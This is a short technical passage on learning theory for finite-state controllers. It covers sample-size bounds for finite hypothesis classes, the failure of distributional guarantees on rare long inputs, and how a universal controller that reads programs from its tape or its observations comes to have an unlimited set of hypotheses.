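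This is enough for some theorems about finite classes. Suppose each controller answers yes or no to each input, and we count never stopping as a no. The formula for a finite class then requires about 1.85 million examples for an error tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5 percent. The length of the tape doesn't affect this number. But the guarantee applies only to new inputs from the same source. If the source rarely produces long inputs, a controller can be wrong on all of them and still satisfy the bound. He and Wu's teaching size covers every length within range, but the learner has to be right on every input up to that size.

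The assumption that every behavior needs at most K states is false. Comparing strings and signaling perfect squares both have short, finite rules, but for any K, both eventually need more than K states. The assumption is too restrictive even for learning about small worlds, because no deterministic K-state predictor can learn every K-state world.

Counting the controllers gives a finite number of behaviors only if the tape always starts blank or the theorist also counts its possible starting contents. A single universal controller can run any program written on its tape, so it can produce any computable behavior if the tape starts with the right program.

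The agent can also receive the program later, as part of its observations. If we treat everything the agent observes as input, a universal controller that starts with a blank tape still has only one behavior, which is to do what its instructions specify. But if we count the forecasting rules it can come to use, their number is unlimited. Its hypotheses then form a growing list, even though its controller never changes.
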